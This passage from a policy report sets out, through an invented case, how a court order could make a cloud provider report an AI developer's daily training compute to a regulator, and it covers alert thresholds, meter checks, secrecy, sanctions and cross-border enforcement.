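Outsiders can't judge whether secrecy has become routine unless they know how often courts allow it. Each year, the court should publish how many monitoring orders came with a secrecy direction, how many directions judges refused or renewed, how long the longest lasted and how many are still in force. It should also publish how many developers the authority told about the monitoring afterwards, and how many prosecutions there were for tipping off and for leaking.

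US companies that receive national security letters can publish the number they receive only as a range, such as 0 to 499, unless the government allows more detail. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit upheld the government's refusal to let Twitter give exact figures. A range that wide would be useless for compute orders, because a country might make only five a year.

But exact numbers could reveal an investigation. If Denby had three large customers and reported one secret order, each would have good reason to worry. The simplest answer is to delay publication. If the court published its totals each July for the previous calendar year, the 180-day limit on secrecy would already have expired for every civil order counted. Providers could publish their own exact figures at the same time, leaving out any criminal cases in which a judge had extended the secrecy.

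## Running an order from service to expiry

One short file a day can be enough to run a compute monitoring order. On a cluster of 100,000 H100s, one day's computing is normally about 3.4% of a 10^26 FLOP threshold, so an authority can work out in advance how much computing could go unreported if a file is late or missing. Following a developer that moves its training run to another country is much harder, and a monitoring order doesn't let anyone stop a run.

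This section continues the invented Larkhill case. The regulator has now obtained Denby's logs, which show 42% utilisation over the 50 days. The computing was split equally between two jobs, which used about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP each. One job has ended. Larkhill has put the other on an enlarged cluster of 100,000 H100s, rented for four more months, and has reserved a second cluster abroad. It still hasn't sent a notice. The judge accepts that Larkhill is about to break its duty and makes a 90-day order on a Monday, which is day 1.

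### The model order

This wording is not law anywhere. In plain words, the order could read:

1. Denby must measure Larkhill's computing on the 100,000 H100 chips in Hall 2 of its Northfield data centre.
2. For each day, Denby must report the chips, running times, chip-hours and operations of every job of at least 1,000 chips, under a random label that stays the same throughout. It must add the remaining chip-hours and the cluster's electricity use.
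3. Denby must not send messages, code, training data, model weights or other customers' usage.
4. Denby must send each day's file to the regulator's monitoring officer by noon the next day, and send the court a hash of the raw readings.
5. Until the end of day 30, Denby must not reveal this order to anyone outside the permitted group.
6. Denby must keep the raw readings sealed for 30 days, or until any dispute about them ends. The regulator must delete its files 90 days after the case closes, including any appeal.
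7. The readings cover days 1 to 89. The last file is due at noon on day 90, and the order expires that day. The judge will review it on day 30.
8. This order does not allow anyone to stop, slow or change Larkhill's work.

The readings end a day early so that the last file arrives within the 90 days. If they ran to day 90, the last file would be due after Denby's duty to send it had expired.

### The daily limit and the alert levels

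At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day, or 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP over a 90-day quarter, so a quarterly report could miss three full runs.

The chips can exceed 40% utilisation, so a cautious regulator also needs to know their physical limit, which is 8.5% of the threshold a day at peak 16-bit speed, or about twice that with 8-bit numbers.

Alerts have to allow for the delivery time. If a job passes an alert level just after midnight, the regulator learns of it at noon the next day, 36 hours later. The level should therefore be:

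alert level = threshold − daily output × (days of warning wanted + 1.5)

This gives 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP for ten days' warning at 40% utilisation, and 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP for four days' warning. The regulator rounds both figures down.

| Trigger | Alert level | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A job's running total | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Check the sums and search again for a notice from Larkhill |
| A job's running total | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | A senior official decides whether to contact Larkhill |
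| The cluster's output in one day | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, equal to 50% utilisation | Ask Denby about extra chips or 8-bit numbers |
| No file | 1 p.m. | Telephone Denby's duty engineer |
| Difference between readings and electricity | 3% | Ask the court's expert to check |
| Fall in busy chips from one day to the next | 10,000 chips | Ask Denby whether a job ended or hardware failed |

If every chip worked on one job at peak 16-bit speed, the second alert would still come about 20 hours before the job passed the threshold. The alert could come too late if the chips ran near their peak 8-bit speed, so the regulator also watches the daily output.

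Lower levels produce more false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari describe the same trade-off for their workload classifier, where a regulator looking for hidden training might want more sensitivity than a provider would. Here, a false alarm takes up perhaps an hour of an analyst's time, so the regulator can set the levels low.

### Service and the first week

English rules for bank orders offer a sensible procedure for notifying the respondent. Under *The Criminal Procedure Rules 2020* (2020), as they stood in April 2024, the respondent and anyone else affected normally had to have two business days to comment before a court could decide an application in their absence. But the court could proceed without someone whose presence would prejudice the investigation. A new edition replaced these rules in 2025.

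In this case Denby gets two days' notice and Larkhill gets none. The cluster performs about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, or twice that if the notice period runs over a weekend. The delay is acceptable because giving notice can reveal, for instance, that Denby's usage records don't close until 10 a.m.

The regulator serves the order on Denby's legal department on the afternoon of day 1. The order should warn Denby not to falsify, conceal or destroy relevant material, as the UK's *Notice of Application for an Account Monitoring Order* warns banks. Denby may delete raw readings automatically every few days, so its engineers need to switch off the deletion at once.

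For the first week, an engineer prepares each file by hand from Denby's existing usage records. The automatic feed starts on day 8, and the court's expert tests it against a meter that covers only this cluster. The recent enlargement makes the test easier. With 60,000 chips busy, the cluster used 2.06 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day, and with 100,000 busy it uses 3.38. Each extra chip therefore adds about 33 kilowatt-hours a day, and the rest of the hall uses about 0.08 GWh:

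expected GWh = 0.08 + (busy chips × 33 / 1,000,000)

If Denby reports 95,000 busy chips, the meter should show about 3.2 GWh. The expert accepts a difference of up to 3%, or roughly 3,000 chips. The test would therefore expose a large hidden job, but one within that margin could go undetected and perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP by day 89, which is 9% of the threshold.

Both records must also start and end the day at the same moment. Rahman and Tajdari synchronised their meter with the chip's readings to within half a second. Daily totals don't need that precision, but if one record ran an hour behind the other on a day when the cluster shut down, the totals could differ by 4% and cause a false alert.

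### Routine reports and an alarm

Larkhill's job uses 85,000 chips at 41% utilisation and adds about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP a day. If nothing changes, the regulator can expect these results:

| Day | Job's total at midnight | What the regulator learns at noon the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP | The job has passed the first alert level |
| 9 | 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP | The job has passed the second alert level |
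| 16 | 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP | The job has passed the threshold |
| 33 | 1.52 × 10^26 FLOP | The job has passed 1.5 × 10^26, where the duty to arrange an outside safety test applies |

The first alert arrives before the automatic feed is ready, so it is worth preparing the files by hand. The second alert arrives at noon on day 10 and gives the regulator six days before the job passes the threshold. The expert recalculates two days' totals from the raw readings and finds no error.

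The regulator would now do better to ask the judge to end the secrecy and then warn Larkhill than to wait until day 17, when it would have proof of a breach and could seek a fine. The duty exists so that the regulator learns about a large run before it happens, and a regulator that watches in silence allows the breach it is supposed to prevent. The warning might make Larkhill move the job abroad, but Denby has already saved the evidence.

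In this version, the judge lifts the secrecy on day 11, the regulator writes to Larkhill on day 12, and Larkhill sends its notice on day 14. The readings continue because the regulator still needs to know whether Larkhill arranges the safety test in time.

### Four failures

Suppose a disk fails and Denby sends no files for days 5 and 6. The job's total was 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the end of day 4. By the end of day 6 it would reach 7.2 × 10^25 at its usual rate, but it could reach 8.3 × 10^25, above the second alert level, if the whole cluster ran at peak 16-bit speed. The regulator should act as if the job had passed that level until Denby recovers the raw readings. But it shouldn't use the higher figure as evidence against Larkhill, which didn't cause the gap.

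**Readings that disagree with the meter.** Denby reports 60,000 busy chips, but the meter shows 3.38 GWh instead of the expected 2.06 GWh. The extra electricity is about what 40,000 more chips would use, and those chips could perform 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day. Denby's software might have dropped a job from the list, or somebody might have removed it. If the meter shows too little electricity, the likelier causes are a faulty meter or double counting. The expert should check the raw readings before the regulator accuses anyone.

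**Work moved to an unlisted site.** Such a move is harder to recognise because the readings and the meter still agree. The number of busy chips falls from 95,000 to 10,000, electricity use falls with it, and the job's total stops at 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Larkhill might have finished the model, abandoned it or copied it to the cluster abroad. If Larkhill copied it, an equally large cluster at 40% utilisation would take the total past the threshold in about a week.

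Denby's network records could show whether a very large file left the site that day, but the regulator would have to ask the judge for them. Rahman and Tajdari cite Seferis and Fist's argument that authorities can detect a training run split among several providers if each provider can recognise training on its own chips. The other providers would have to cooperate, and this order covers only Denby.

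**An order can be renewed out of habit.** This failure is visible in the paperwork but not in the files. On day 75 an official resubmits the original application with new dates, without mentioning that Larkhill has sent its notice and passed the safety test. The access log shows that nobody has opened a file for 30 days. Another 90 days of readings would expose Larkhill's training schedule without answering any question.

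### Changing, renewing and ending the order

On day 20 Denby asks to deliver its files at 3 p.m. instead of noon, because its usage records close late. The judge can agree without a hearing, because the cluster performs only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in three hours, or 0.4% of the threshold. If Denby asked to report once a week, the judge should refuse, because a job could then pass the second alert level up to seven and a half days before the regulator heard about it, and pass the threshold in the meantime.

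Under the English rules, changing an order follows much the same procedure as the original application. Whoever asks for a change must state that the application is true and includes everything material, which would apply to Denby as well as the regulator. Section 375 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* allows an officer other than the original applicant to apply to change or end a bank order, so a case need not wait until one particular official is available.

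Larkhill can also apply once it knows about the order, and might argue that its notice has made the order unnecessary. On day 30 the judge could reply that the safety test is due within three days and keep the readings going until then.

Like the UK's bank laws, a compute law should have no renewal clause. To get more time, a regulator would make a new application by day 80, so that the judge could decide before the readings stopped. The regulator would have to include everything material, including any weeks of uneventful files. It should also explain what the last 30 files changed and what the next 30 might reveal. *The Criminal Procedure Rules 2020* required applicants to estimate how long the judge would need to read the papers, and a similar rule for compute orders would help to stop judges approving repeat applications in a minute or two.

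If the regulator missed the deadline, the order would expire. If a new order took effect two days later, at most 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP would go unmonitored, assuming peak 16-bit speed, and Denby's own records would probably cover those two days.

In this case Larkhill completes the safety test on day 31. The regulator confirms the result and asks the judge to discharge the order on day 36, more than seven weeks early. If the case closes on day 40, the regulator must delete its files by day 130.

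### Contempt, appeals and costs

If Denby ignored the order, the main sanction in England would be contempt of court. According to the notes in *The Criminal Procedure Rules* (2025), the Crown Court can punish someone who disobeys its order with up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. A company can't go to prison, so Denby would face a fine.

Two of the contempt rules would cause problems. The accused normally gets at least ten business days' notice of the hearing, and in those two weeks the cluster could perform 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost half the threshold. The court must also publicly announce the accused's name, the conduct and the punishment, even if it heard part of the case in private. An announcement that Denby had disobeyed a monitoring order could tip off Larkhill. A compute law should allow an urgent hearing within two days and let the judge postpone the announcement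 until the secrecy ends.

It should also name the court. Larkhill's duty is civil, and in England the High Court handles account monitoring orders for civil recovery cases under separate rules.

The fine has to be large enough to matter. In an investigation into North Korea's finances, the US government asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to fine three Chinese banks $50,000 a day each until they handed over their records. At an assumed $2 an hour for each chip, Larkhill pays Denby $4.8 million a day, so a $50,000 daily fine would equal about 15 minutes' rent. A daily fine of 10% of the rent, or $480,000, would be harder to ignore. Denby shouldn't pay anything for an accidental fault that it reported promptly and repaired.

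Appeals can take longer than a training run. The D.C. Circuit dismissed a foreign state-owned company's first appeal against a subpoena for lack of jurisdiction. The company appealed again after the trial court held it in contempt and fined it $50,000 a day, though the fine was on hold during the appeal. A provider shouldn't have to disobey an order before it can appeal. A compute law could let Denby appeal directly and require the court to rule within five business days. Denby would save its readings under seal until the ruling.

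#### Who pays

Neither of the UK's account monitoring provisions specifies who pays for the work. The government's guide, *Criminal Procedure Rules 2025 and Criminal Practice Directions 2023*, describes separate rules on costs, but these cover legal fees, not the cost of building a feed.

Denby's bill might look like this, using invented prices:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Three engineers for five days at $1,000 a day each | $15,000 |
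| Equipment and sealed storage | $20,000 |
| One hour of checks a day for 89 days at $125 an hour | About $11,000 |
| Total | About $46,000 |

This is less than a quarter of an hour's rent for the cluster. The regulator should still pay it, because Denby has done nothing wrong and having to pay gives the regulator a reason to ask for less data. The regulator should also pay the court's expert. If a court later finds that Larkhill broke the law, the court could make Larkhill repay both. The cost would be higher relative to the rent for a small provider that had no usage records and had to install new meters.

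### Stopping a run

Even if the job passed the threshold on day 16 without a notice, the monitoring order wouldn't let the regulator switch off any chips. Financial law also separates the power to monitor from the power to intervene. An English prosecutor has to apply for a *restraint order* to prevent a defendant from disposing of property that a court may later confiscate.

The equivalent for compute would be a *suspension order*, which would let a judge make Larkhill pause a named job. No law in force appears to give courts this power over a run that has merely crossed a compute threshold, though two of the pending US bills would let federal officials order shutdowns in serious cases. A suspension order would need much stronger evidence than a monitoring order, because Larkhill would lose $4.8 million a day in rent alone and a late notice isn't evidence that a model is dangerous. The law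 should require evidence of serious harm, an early hearing for Larkhill, a short time limit and a way to claim compensation if the regulator was wrong.

A pause should also preserve the model. If Denby cut the power, Larkhill might lose recent work, and investigators might lose evidence of what the model could do. The judge could let Larkhill save a copy before the job stopped.

Denby might also panic after receiving a monitoring order and cancel Larkhill's contract, which would alert Larkhill and end the readings. Department of Justice Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) includes a form of order that requires someone to keep an account open until a set date to help an investigation. A compute law could include a similar power, but it should be separate from the monitoring order because it would force Denby to keep serving a customer it no longer wanted.

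### Data centres abroad

If Larkhill had moved its job to the cluster it had reserved abroad, the regulator's options would have depended on who owned that cluster. If Denby owned it, the judge might have been able to order Denby to supply the readings, because Denby has a business within the court's jurisdiction. If the owner was a foreign provider with no local business, the judge would have had little power over it. Once the secrecy had ended, the judge could have ordered Larkhill itself to report on the foreign cluster, though self-reported figures would have been less reliable.

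The case of the three Chinese banks shows how far US courts will go in enforcing demands for records from foreign companies. American investigators wanted records about a company that allegedly acted as a front for North Korea. Freshfields' *Banks face difficult decisions on compliance with US subpoenas* (2019) explains that two of the banks had branches in the United States. The third had only a correspondent account, which a foreign bank holds with an American one, and the government subpoenaed it under a law written for such accounts. In July 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld the demands against all three banks and ruled that the third bank's subpoena could cover transactions connected with the account wherever they had taken place.

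A compute provider might have no equivalent link. Legislators could create one by requiring any foreign provider that rents large clusters to domestic developers to appoint a local representative who can receive court orders. The representative would need money or other assets in the country so that the court could collect a fine.

#### Conflicting laws

The banks objected that Chinese law barred them from giving records to foreign authorities except through an agreement between the two governments. The American Law Institute's *DC Circuit Court Cites Foreign Relations 4th* describes how the trial court weighed the factors that US judges use when another country's law conflicts with a demand for information. These include how important the information is, whether it could be obtained another way, and each country's interests. The court ruled for the United States.

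A compute feed could create a sharper conflict than the one the banks faced over a single demand for existing records. A provider under the model order would have to send 89 files and might break foreign law with each one. Its local staff could face prosecution at home while the company faced fines abroad. Before making such an order, the judge should ask for a foreign lawyer's opinion and consider whether foreign law would allow a weekly total even if it prohibited a daily list of jobs. The provider should also have to show that the conflict is real, since a company could choose a country for its secrecy laws.

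#### Mutual assistance

The alternative is to ask the other government for help, usually under a *mutual legal assistance* agreement. A court in that country can then order the provider to act, which avoids the conflict of laws. Courts in England and Wales, for example, can make orders and receive evidence to help courts abroad.

The drawback is speed. K&L Gates' *DC Circuit Upholds Foreign Banks Contempt for Noncompliance with US Subpoenas* (2019) reports that American officials bypassed the agreement with China because they considered its past responses slow and ineffective. Going to court was also slow, as the appeal court ruled 124 days after the trial court's deadline of 28 March 2019. In that time, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for four runs that reach the threshold.

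Governments would have to agree on a faster process in advance. Two regulators could agree that, when one made a request, the other would ask its providers to preserve usage records within a day. A local judge would then decide whether to release the records, which would stay in the country where the chips were until the judge had ruled. The arrangement would work best between countries with similar thresholds, because a court may be unwilling to help enforce a duty that its own law doesn't recognise. A developer determined to avoid monitoring would look for a country with no such agreement, but it would also need to find tens of thousands of advanced chips there.
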